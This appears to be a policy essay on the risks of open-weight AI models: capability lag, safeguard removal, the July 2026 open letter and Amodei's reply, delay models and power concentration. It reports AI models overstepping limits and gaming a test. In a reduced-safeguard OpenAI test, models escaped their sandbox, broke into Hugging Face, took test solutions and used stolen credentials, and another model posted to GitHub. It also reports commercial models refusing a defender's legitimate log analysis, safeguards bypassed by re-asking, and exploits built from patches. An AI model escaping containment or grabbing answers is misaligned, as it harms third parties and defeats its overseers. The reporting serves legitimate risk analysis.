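Chinese companies publish the most capable open-weight models. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and released the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI reports in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that the model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Two closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 66.4 and 58.2 percent.

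GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, led all open-weight models in October on the hacking index described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Z.ai began offering the model's successor, GLM-5.4, in November. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes the company's plan to publish the weights only after "necessary safety hardening".

Several groups have estimated how far open models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first performed as well. The AI Security Institute did this for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, compared Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 with American models. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of test questions, 8 of them private.

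| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

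The lag is about twice as long on private tests as on public ones, perhaps because developers can train on material that resembles public test questions. For hacking, the AI Security Institute found that the lag was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and had since narrowed.

The time before a particular person can use a capability can differ from the lag between release dates. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialized chips. Few individuals own such equipment, but others can rent it. The hardware needed for a given capability also tends to shrink over time. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

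Downloadable models are already useful to attackers. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave one such model, GLM-5.3, the security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For roughly $1,000 each, the model turned the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases that needed only one click from the victim.

### What happens to safeguards after release

A company that runs its own model can monitor requests, ban users and withdraw the model. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year, in the same way. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, put that model's downloads at over 3 million a month.

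Most safeguards do not survive publication either. Many companies run filters alongside a model to catch dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can run the model without them. Developers also train models to refuse such requests, which changes the weights themselves, but more training can reverse this. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make removing them laborious. Only one person has to do it, because that person can then post the altered model online for everyone else. People have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

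Some attackers would not need an altered copy. Safeguards barely hindered the AI Security Institute's hacking tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks on software, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did.

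A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. According to Casper and colleagues, this filtering has worked best when developers removed whole areas of science, and some experiments greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. But one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective, and filtering does little to change simple tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Researchers do not yet know how well filtering works for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

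Moonshot has since provided some evidence on that question. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for the version it published. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, this version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 percent for the older K3. Removing the material therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the rest, and a developer could hardly remove that and still sell a coding model.

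Filtering may do more against biological misuse, since a model can be an excellent programmer without knowing any virology. But someone with the weights and the papers that were left out could try to train the knowledge back in. Retraining is much harder than deleting a filter, so leaving the papers out would stop some people who lack the skill, at least until someone more capable published the retrained model.

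### The July 2026 letter and the reply

In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, a group of companies and organizations responded with an open letter. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted. Anthropic did not sign. By early August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

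Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let a small firm or university build on an advanced model without training one, that competition lowers prices, and that customers can avoid dependence on a single supplier. They concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

Their security argument is that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many teams will find more flaws than a few teams would. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against "premature restrictions".

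Both parts have some force for software, where defenders can distribute a fix. But the only attacks the letter discusses are cyberattacks, and it never mentions biology, where attackers probably have the advantage once they have a working weapon. The argument about single points of failure is a good reason to have several suppliers, but like other arguments for redundancy, it does not show that attackers will do less harm.

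Dario Amodei replied within days on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would not prevent misuse, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He said such a ban would only protect companies like his from competition.

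His greatest concern, though, was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for permanent military superiority or repression, which could happen whether or not anyone published the weights. He therefore wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. To address misuse by individuals, he proposed mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He added that the testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thought China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

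Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and control. He rejected the idea that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of a model that could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, when defending against it would take years. The signatories had written more cautiously that openness "may be" an important path to safety.

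Both sides therefore oppose banning open-weight models as a category, but the signatories want evidence of harm before any restriction, while Amodei wants models tested before release. Nobody can recall a published model, so evidence that it caused harm can only affect decisions about later models. Amodei, however, does not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails its tests. If the developer may not publish it, the test amounts to a ban on that model. Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so the question could not be put off for long.

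Commercial interest is a poor guide to who is right, because companies on both sides have one. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a company may restrict a model too much if it earns money from controlled access and bears none of the harm to defenders who are shut out. It may also release a model too freely if it profits from wide adoption while others suffer from the misuse.

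As of October 2026, the US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower steps, such as procurement bans and support for American open models. The White House has a voluntary program that reviews some closed models for cyber risk. As of August, the program reportedly did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

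### Marginal risk

The claim that restriction delays the wrong people starts from marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do by other means. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued for this standard in 2024, when critics often condemned open models for giving answers that anyone could find with a search engine. In Commey's summary, they argued that an open model's risk has to be measured against its substitutes. They also traced both the benefits and the harms of open models to two features, easy customization and weak monitoring.

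Suppose someone has a 10 percent chance of completing a harmful task with existing tools and a 12 percent chance with a new model. The model's marginal risk is 2 percentage points, even if its answers look alarming. Marginal risk is the right way to judge a single release, because withholding the model would still leave the 10 percent chance.

Marginal risk works less well for judging a series of releases. Each published model becomes one of the existing tools that people compare the next one with. If each of 20 releases raised the chance of success by a tenth of its current value, every one would look minor, but together they would multiply it almost sevenfold. Anyone using marginal risk to decide a general policy should therefore compare a world in which developers keep publishing with one in which they stop at some level.

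The standard also does not specify which users' substitutes count. A foreign intelligence agency may be able to steal a model that a hospital cannot get at all, so releasing the model's weights can help the hospital a great deal while adding almost nothing to what the agency can do.

### Whom restriction delays

Commey's model makes this comparison for each group separately. A laboratory has trained a model that could help both attackers and defenders. If it withholds the weights, other people look for an adequate substitute, which they might steal, build, buy through an intermediary or get from a rival's release. Group *i* finds a substitute at a constant rate λᵢ per year, so the probability of having one by time *t* is

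1 − e^(−λᵢ*t*)

and the average wait is 1/λᵢ years. If a group has several independent routes, their rates add. For example, one route with an average wait of two years and another with an average wait of three give a combined rate of 1/2 + 1/3 per year, and so an average wait of 1.2 years.

In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminals, find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year, or after an average wait of about 1.05 years. Ordinary defenders, such as volunteers who maintain software, find one at a rate of 0.70 a year, or after about 1.43 years. Commey chose these rates as illustrations, because nobody has measured the real ones.

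Restriction gives attackers an advantage in access exactly when their rate is higher than the defenders' rate. To show this, Commey adds up the time each group spends with the capability and gives less weight to later years. With a discount rate *ρ*, group *i*'s total is

*A*ᵢ = λᵢ / [*ρ*(λᵢ + *ρ*)]

which rises with λᵢ. At the baseline *ρ* of 0.35, a group with access from the start would have 2.86 discounted years. Under restriction, attackers have 2.09 and defenders 1.90. The attackers' advantage is 0.18 of a year, or about two months, so at these rates restriction hurts defenders more but not by much.

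Immediate release gives the capability to everyone at once. At time *t*, it has made a difference only to those who would not have found a substitute by then. If *qᵢ* is how useful the capability is to group *i*, release adds

*qᵢ* · e^(−λᵢ*t*)

to that group's expected capability at time *t*. The table shows the result if the capability is equally useful to everyone (*q* = 1). It includes opportunistic attackers, people who would misuse a model they could easily download but have no other way to get one, so that their rate is close to zero.

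| Time after release | Added for sophisticated attackers | Added for defenders | Added for opportunistic attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 years | 0.06 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

If sophisticated attackers were the only threat, the first three columns would favor release. After a year, release has added more to defenders than to attackers, and after three years it has added about twice as much to defenders.

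The result is sensitive to how useful the capability is to each side. Commey's baseline case assumes it is worth 1.10 to sophisticated attackers and 0.95 to defenders. Release then adds more to attackers for the first seven months and more to defenders afterward. At one year it adds 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders, close enough that a small change in any assumed value would reverse the order.

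An incident in July 2026 supports the claim about defenders. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company's security team tried to analyze more than 17,000 of its actions with commercial models. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. According to Commey, the team finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. The attack came mainly from an internal research model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. Restrictions meant to stop attackers therefore delayed a defender, and keeping the research model internal did not prevent it from doing harm.

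Hugging Face could have used a private copy of GLM-5.2, so the incident does not show that everyone needed access to the model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk at SaferAI, replied in the same article that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot.

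### Attackers with no other route

Opportunistic attackers have the most to gain from release. The first part of the objection, that determined attackers will get the capability anyway, does not apply to them. A disturbed person with little money cannot steal weights from a laboratory or train a model, so restriction denies them nearly all the capability they would gain from release.

Their weight in the comparison need not be large. Let *φ* stand for how much benefit or harm each group produces from a unit of capability, and *I* for the cost of being unable to undo a release. Commey compares

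*φ*_D × (added for defenders) with *φ*_S × (added for sophisticated attackers) + *φ*_O × (added for opportunists) + *I*

where D, S and O are the three groups. Take the one-year figures in the table, let sophisticated attackers do as much harm with a unit as defenders prevent, and ignore *I*. Release is then beneficial only if opportunists do less than about 11 percent as much harm per unit. With cyberattacks, most opportunists might be petty thieves whom ordinary security stops, so this condition could hold. With a contagious germ it could fail because of one person.

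However, a single company's ability to keep a capability from opportunists is seriously limited. The rate at which opportunists find substitutes is near zero only if nobody else publishes a comparable model. In Commey's model, each group finds substitutes independently, but in reality a rival's release reaches all groups on the same day. If comparable weights arrived after six months on average, the opportunists' rate would be 2 a year. After one year, an earlier release would have added only 0.14 to their expected capability instead of 1.00. While the lag stays at four to seven months, withholding one model mostly just delays opportunists by that long. To keep a capability from them for longer, all the leading developers would have to withhold it.

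Commey represents irreversibility as a one-time loss from publishing, but irreversibility also affects when to publish, because a company can publish a withheld model later but cannot withdraw a published one. Suppose a release brings 10 units of benefit if the model proves harmless and 100 units of harm if it proves dangerous, with a 5 percent chance of danger. Publishing now has an expected value of 9.5 − 5, or 4.5 units. If a year of testing would reveal which case is true and reduce the benefit to 9, waiting is worth 0.95 × 9, or about 8.6 units. That is nearly twice the value of publishing now, even though publishing now would be worthwhile on average. If the testing would reveal nothing, waiting only delays the release by a year.

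Commey's model does not handle ruin well, because it takes the cost of a catastrophe as an input. In the baseline case, the cost of irreversibility is 0.38 units for weights published with safeguards and 0.52 for weights with minimal restrictions. Someone who thinks an AI model could help end civilization would use a far larger number, which could make Commey's model favor restriction at any speed of substitution. Attackers who substitute quickly strengthen the case for release only up to a point. Even if restriction does nothing to stop them, the harm from arming opportunists may still exceed the benefit to defenders.

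Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with minimal restrictions. In the baseline case, early access for defenders is narrowly better than publication with safeguards, and the other two are clearly worse. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, however, publication with safeguards is best most often, in 43.6 percent of combinations, followed by early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent.

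These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access rose to 32.3 percent, almost level with publication with safeguards at 33.4 percent. The reasons for the differences are more informative, and one is the level of opportunistic misuse. Controlled access was best in only 2.5 percent of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2 percent when it was in the highest quarter.

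The baseline case also assumes that safeguards on published weights deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' effectiveness by 13 percent. The 62 percent figure looks high because many altered models are already online, and an opportunist who cannot remove a safeguard can download a copy from someone who has. If safeguards deter few people, the option that wins most often in Commey's analysis loses much of its advantage over controlled access.

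The delay argument is therefore strong against restricting a model only to keep it from foreign governments, which probably have other ways to get the same capabilities. It is much weaker against restricting capabilities that an unskilled person could use to kill on a large scale, which are the ones that concern Bostrom and Nielsen.

### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander accepts that open-weight models may prove too dangerous to allow, but he opposes fighting them now. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the public resists small sacrifices to prepare for a threat but overreacts once the threat has done some damage. Campaigning early uses up goodwill, so it makes sense only when waiting for the first small disaster would leave too little time to act. He thinks waiting would be too late for a hostile superintelligence, which would hide its intentions until it could win, but not for human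 misuse.

He expects AI-assisted hacking to cause billions of dollars in losses, leading to lawsuits and then a ban, long before the internet collapses. His argument about bioterrorism relies on the record of failed attacks. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an anthrax mailing might kill two people instead of one. He thinks the government would then "go into panic mode and ban everything".

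This argument is persuasive for hacking. Victims can usually rebuild and defenders learn from each incident, so premise 5 does not hold. A wait-and-see policy could still fail if someone disabled many essential systems in the same week, but other attackers would probably have caused smaller disruptions first.

For deliberate mass killing, waiting works if the first serious event is very likely to be a survivable one. The power law that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for chemical and biological terrorism gives a reassuring answer. With an exponent of 0.5, the share of events killing more than 1,000 people that go on to kill more than a billion is

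(1,000,000,000 / 1,000)^(−0.5) = 1/1,000

The other 999 would be disasters after which governments could act. Half of the events above 1,000 deaths would kill fewer than 4,000 people.

The average death toll is far higher than the typical one. If the toll cannot exceed 8 billion, events above 1,000 deaths kill an average of 5.7 million people, and more than four-fifths of that average comes from the one event in a thousand that kills over a billion. So even if waiting works 99.9 percent of the time, most of the expected deaths come from the cases where it fails.

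Bostrom's assumption of five equally likely scales of destruction, from a million deaths to the death of everyone alive, is far less favorable to waiting for a warning. Under it, the first disaster has a two-in-five chance of killing at least a billion people, and even the smallest would kill a million.

The power law describes attacks by people who mostly lacked skill, while Bostrom's scales apply once a technology has removed the need for that skill. Nobody knows which will describe the first major AI-assisted attack, but even a 1 percent chance of Bostrom's case matters. If the power law otherwise applies, the chance that the first event kills over a billion people is about 0.5 percent, five times the figure from the power law alone.

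Alexander himself identifies the main weakness, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempt between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so nine remain after the first. If each takes four months, the interval is three years. If there is on average one attempt of any kind per year, the chance of seeing none in that time is 5 percent. But most such attempts kill nobody and would hardly cause a panic. If serious attempts occur on average once every 25 years, the chance of seeing none is 89 percent.

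He answers that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. That is plausible, and it would shorten the wait for a first attempt. He also expects hacking alone to alarm the public enough to prompt restrictions, but the public might demand limits only on hacking tools and not on biology models. The attack on Hugging Face led to no ban on open weights, though this is weak evidence because a closed model carried out the attack.

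Attackers' effectiveness may not increase gradually. Making a biological weapon takes several steps, and failure at any one can ruin the attempt. If there are five steps and a novice has a 20 percent chance at each, the chance of completing all five is about 0.03 percent. Doubling the chance at each step to 40 percent raises the total to 1 percent, a 32-fold increase. At 90 percent per step, the total is 59 percent. Help that improves every step a little can therefore move attackers quickly past the stage when their attacks are small enough to serve as warnings.

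Death tolls can also jump when an attacker switches from anthrax to a contagious germ, because the number of deaths then depends on how the germ spreads. Alexander notes that most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, do not scale. A small anthrax attack would be a useful warning only if it came before the switch to a contagious germ.

### What a later ban could still achieve

The case for waiting also depends on a government being able to act effectively after the first disaster. A panicked government may pass a sweeping law, but the law cannot remove models from private computers. Suppose a million people have copies of the model responsible for the disaster when a ban takes effect, and 99.9 percent of them delete it. A thousand people will still have copies, and they will include many of those who want the model for the worst reasons.

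A ban imposed after a first disaster would mostly affect models that developers have not yet published. This could be very valuable if, for instance, hackers caused the first disaster and the ban prevented the release of a later model able to help with biological weapons. It would achieve much less if the model already published could be used to repeat the attack. If the remaining copies carried a 1 percent yearly risk of a catastrophe, the risk over 50 years would be about 40 percent, unless defenses improved. Stopping new releases would keep the yearly risk from rising but would not reduce it.

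Governments could also make the existing copies harder to use. A model that needs 64 specialized chips is awkward to hide, and companies that rent out computing power could check for it. This would stop many opportunists for a while. But people with the weights could use the large model to train a smaller one for the task they care about, and run that at home.

No single country could enforce such a ban worldwide. As Commey points out, American chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. China's rules for AI services apply to companies that serve the public in China and cannot recall copies held abroad.

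Waiting for a disaster is also risky for supporters of open models. If Alexander is right that frightened governments overreact, a disaster could lead them to ban the publication of harmless models along with dangerous ones. A narrow rule agreed in advance, covering only models that fail tests for mass harm, might preserve more openness than a law passed in the week after an attack.

Such a rule is possible because open models lag behind closed ones, which gives a warning before anyone has died. When a closed model passes a threshold for dangerous capability, as GPT-6 Astra did for hacking, developers and governments can expect a downloadable equivalent some months later. They can use that time to strengthen defenses, and if the defenses are not ready, they have specific evidence for delaying the open release. There is no such warning if an open model reaches the threshold first, or if a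 company keeps its most capable model secret. The rule also depends on cooperation from the companies that publish the leading open weights. Moonshot's data cuts and Z.ai's decision to delay GLM-5.4 suggest that they will accept some precautions, but each company chose its own and can drop them for its next model.

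## The dangers of keeping capability in few hands, and arrangements in between

Withholding a model from the public still leaves its capabilities with the developer, some of its employees, any government that can give the developer orders, and anyone who steals a copy. Critics of restriction argue that this small group could itself cause ruin, deliberately or by accident.

### Power without many helpers

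Bostrom counts permanent, severe damage to humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction, so a tyranny that nobody could ever remove would also be a form of ruin.

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. For this reason, Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, fears governments less than he fears a few individuals with a virus or an AI system that escapes its makers. He thinks a state can do something terrible only if many people agree to it.

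AI could remove that protection. Suppose a coup needs the help of 100 officials and officers, each with an independent 90 percent chance of obeying. The chance that all 100 obey is about 0.003 percent. If AI did most of the work and the plotters needed only five people, the chance would be 59 percent. Real officials watch what their colleagues do, so the first figure is too low, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer chances to fail. Just as AI could stand in for the specialists a terrorist group lacks, it could replace soldiers and clerks and let a small group rule without consent.

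A company can also abuse its position without planning a coup. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a product's answers when users seemed to be training competing systems. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed it. Konwinski thinks the company's real mistake was assuming that the decision was its to make. The episode is far from tyranny, but it shows that a supplier can change what its customers receive without telling them. If most of the world relied on that supplier, an honest error could reach everyone in the same way, as a common-cause failure.

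### Insiders and thieves

Sanfilippo worries most about leaks. The weights of even the most capable closed model take up only a few terabytes, so one malicious employee with access could copy them. He argues that developers publish open models after testing them and after similar models have been available for some time through companies' servers. A leak could release a stronger model before anyone had finished testing it.

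A company counts as a single holder only if nobody inside it can copy or use the weights alone. Suppose five companies each have 200 employees who can, and each of these employees has a 0.05 percent chance of leaking the weights in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 39 percent. If copying the weights took two people, and any two willing employees at the same company would find each other, the chance would fall to about 2 percent.

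The risk of a leak is a good reason to guard the strongest models better but a weak reason to publish them. Publishing a dangerous model makes its spread certain, which is worse than a 39 percent chance, and a thief may keep a stolen copy private. Instead of publishing everything, Sanfilippo wants common security rules inside the laboratories and a joint safety organization with experts from around the world and recognition from governments, because he thinks no company should judge alone whether its own model is safe.

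### Accidents inside laboratories

He also expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports this view. It began as an OpenAI test of how well several models could hack with their refusals reduced (OpenAI, 2026). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. The test environment had no direct internet connection, only a channel for installing software packages.

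The models found an unknown flaw in the software behind that channel and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. From there they used stolen credentials and other unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's production systems, and took solutions to the test from a database. OpenAI says all the evidence suggests that the models were only trying to get a solution to the test.

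Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had announced where the attack came from, reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models, which could have been much more serious because so many people download models from the site. OpenAI's staff had independently noticed the unusual activity, but when they contacted Hugging Face, its team had already detected the intrusion and begun to contain it. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

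There was another such failure that month. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the day before OpenAI acknowledged its role in the breach, it described pausing a pre-release model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Leading laboratories are a likely place for accidents because they have the most capable models first and test them with reduced safeguards before anyone knows what the models can do. Restricting access does not reduce this risk, but publishing the prototype would not have made the test safer either, and it would have let thousands of other people run similar tests with weaker containment. If each organization testing such a model had a 1 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, four organizations would have a 4 percent chance of at least one, and 400 would have a 98 percent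 chance.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case against concentration in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They criticize nonproliferation policies, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licenses, export controls and bans on open weights. They doubt governments can enforce these policies for long, because the knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. In the meantime, they argue, the policies reduce competition and create single points of failure.

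They would instead make resilience the main goal, which means preparing before harm occurs to limit the damage. They think most defenses against misuse belong outside the model, so developers who try to build a model that nobody can misuse are putting their effort in the wrong place. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, but a mail filter can check the sender and the links.

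This argument is convincing for fraud and for much of computer security. It requires that defenses exist and that there is enough time to install them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect there to be time because they think AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did. But hacking ability has since advanced much faster than hospitals replace old computers. Recovery is also impossible after a total loss, so resilience against a germ that could kill billions would have to include stopping the attack or containing it almost at once.

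Konwinski gives a related reason for wide participation: "Safety is error correction." Medicine, aviation and engineering improved because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He accepts that AI could help people build biological weapons, and does not want openness regardless of the risk. He proposes a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, where scientists from many institutions would share leading models and enough computing power to work on them. The commons would add independent scrutiny without necessarily giving everyone the weights, though each researcher with direct access to them would be another possible source of a leak.

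Ben Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, argues that neither openness nor secrecy is safe in itself. Goertzel leads SingularityNET, a project to build AI on a network that nobody owns. The answer, he argues, turns on seven questions:

1. Does the most capable AI need giant computers that governments can find and monitor?
2. Can people see what it is doing?
3. Does it improve itself gradually or suddenly?
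4. Can someone run a copy alone?
5. Does a large shared network stay ahead of small breakaway copies?
6. Does an early lead help attackers or defenders more?
7. Are the people in charge well-meaning and competent?

The first question matters most for plans to pause or license AI. If capable systems could run on ordinary computers scattered around the world, inspectors would have no large installation to visit. Today's leading models need such installations for training, so Goertzel is relying on a different design of his own, which has not yet matched those models.

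He admits the weakest point in his case, which is that an attacker may need only a brief advantage in one field, while defenders need to be ahead in every field that matters. He imagines a group using an AI system with a tenth of the shared network's intelligence to make a germ, then waiting in a bunker while it kills most of humanity. He answers that company secrecy offers no robust protection against this either. That may be true, but the vulnerable-world argument rests mainly on the germ case, so his concession leaves the strongest part of that argument unanswered.

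### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom's remedies would concentrate power much further. His remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities is policing that could stop almost anyone preparing an act of mass destruction. To show what this might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software analyzes the recordings in real time, and officers review anything suspicious and can send a police unit or a drone. He estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, governments could monitor everyone on Earth for less than 1 percent of world GDP.

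Such policing would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose each of the 8,000 people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual makes one attempt, and a single success is enough for devastation. If the police stop 99.99 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 55 percent. They would have to stop 99.9999 percent to bring that chance below 1 percent.

Every country would also have to take part, because one state without controls could shelter the person who releases the germ. Bostrom turns to global governance partly for this reason and partly because of war between states. Surveillance of citizens does little to prevent such wars and might make them worse, since the bloodiest wars have been between states with strong control over their populations. Under his hypothesis, the necessary authority could even come from one superpower able to impose its will in an emergency.

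He doubts that governments could wait for a clear danger before building all this. A surveillance system would take many years to build, while a blogger might work out how to misuse a published discovery within days. He raises the option of building the system early and keeping it on standby, but admits that this would make oppression more likely. He also admits that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

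*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (Tabarrok, 2022) argues that a world surveillance state would increase the risk of catastrophe even if the vulnerable world hypothesis were true. The state would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reasons to crush dissent and block any invention that might strengthen a rival. It would also want advanced weapons and AI for itself, and so would seek the technologies it was supposed to suppress. Nothing would ensure that it kept to its purpose. Existing governments already subsidize farming and fossil fuels in ways that harm the public, because small groups benefit, and Tabarrok sees no reason why a larger government would resist such groups better.

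Readers objected that the essay treats Bostrom's analysis as a recommendation, and Tabarrok conceded that some of his wording was loose. But the argument about incentives does not depend on that reading. The argument is a serious objection to permanent, worldwide surveillance, but a much weaker one to narrow controls that courts and voters can reverse.

Tabarrok's alternative is to speed up progress on many fronts, so that protective inventions arrive before or together with the dangerous ones. In the urn metaphor, this means drawing many balls at once. The effect may be small. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains one black ball and one antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, it comes out in an earlier handful than the antidote about 45 percent of the time. A commenter pointed out that an antidote protects nobody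 until people have deployed it widely, whereas a weapon may need only one use. Tabarrok replied that what matters is relative cost, so a virus costing $5 per infection might require a vaccine costing $1 per dose. But even a cheap vaccine takes time to make and distribute.

Others question who would act on humanity's behalf. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, discuss proposals to treat threats to the species as matters of security, as governments treat threats to the nation. Governments have traditionally used security to justify exceptional measures, and whoever defines the threat gains the power to choose them. Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite would pursue its own interests, within existing international hierarchies, and call them humanity's. They add that a risk is vaguer and more distant than a threat, so protection against everything that might become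 dangerous has no obvious limit. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the possibility that measures against existential risk will do net harm. These objections don't make a dangerous germ any less dangerous, but they show that a remedy needs its own estimate of the harm it could do, and Bostrom's paper does not include one.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković offers two additions to Bostrom's remedies. The first is to chart which lines of research lead toward dangerous inventions before anyone makes them. He thinks experts could do this because new technologies build on existing ones, much as a mechanic can find a fault in a car without understanding every part. Even an incomplete chart would be useful. But the Castle Bravo test went wrong because experts misjudged a material they already knew, so the chart would contain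 errors. It would also show attackers where to look, and keeping it secret would again put dangerous knowledge in a few hands.

Ćirković also argues that totalitarianism enlarges the apocalyptic residual, which Bostrom's arithmetic treats as a given number of people. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Expanding surveillance could set off a vicious circle in which oppression radicalizes more people and their plots justify more surveillance.

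A system that stopped 90 percent of plots but made them ten times as common would let through as many as if there were no system. But we can't tell from the novel's example how strong this effect is. By Bostrom's own reasoning, doubling the residual would also raise the risk only slightly, unless the capability is so hard to use that almost nobody in today's residual could succeed.

### Too few holders and too many

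One calculation can include both dangers. Suppose *k* holders have a capability, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of misusing it disastrously. The holders also serve as safeguards, for example by detecting outside attacks or resisting a government that turns on its citizens, and each has a 20 percent chance of failing in that role. Disaster follows if any holder misuses the capability or if all *k* safeguards fail. If everything is independent, the chance of disaster is

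1 − 0.999ᵏ × (1 − 0.2ᵏ)

The table gives the results and two variations, all based on invented inputs. In the first variation, a tenth of safeguard failures have a shared cause that disables every holder's safeguard. In the second, failures are independent, but each holder also has a 1 percent chance of seizing power in a way that nobody can stop.

| Holders | Independent failures | Some shared failures | Unstoppable power grabs |
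|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
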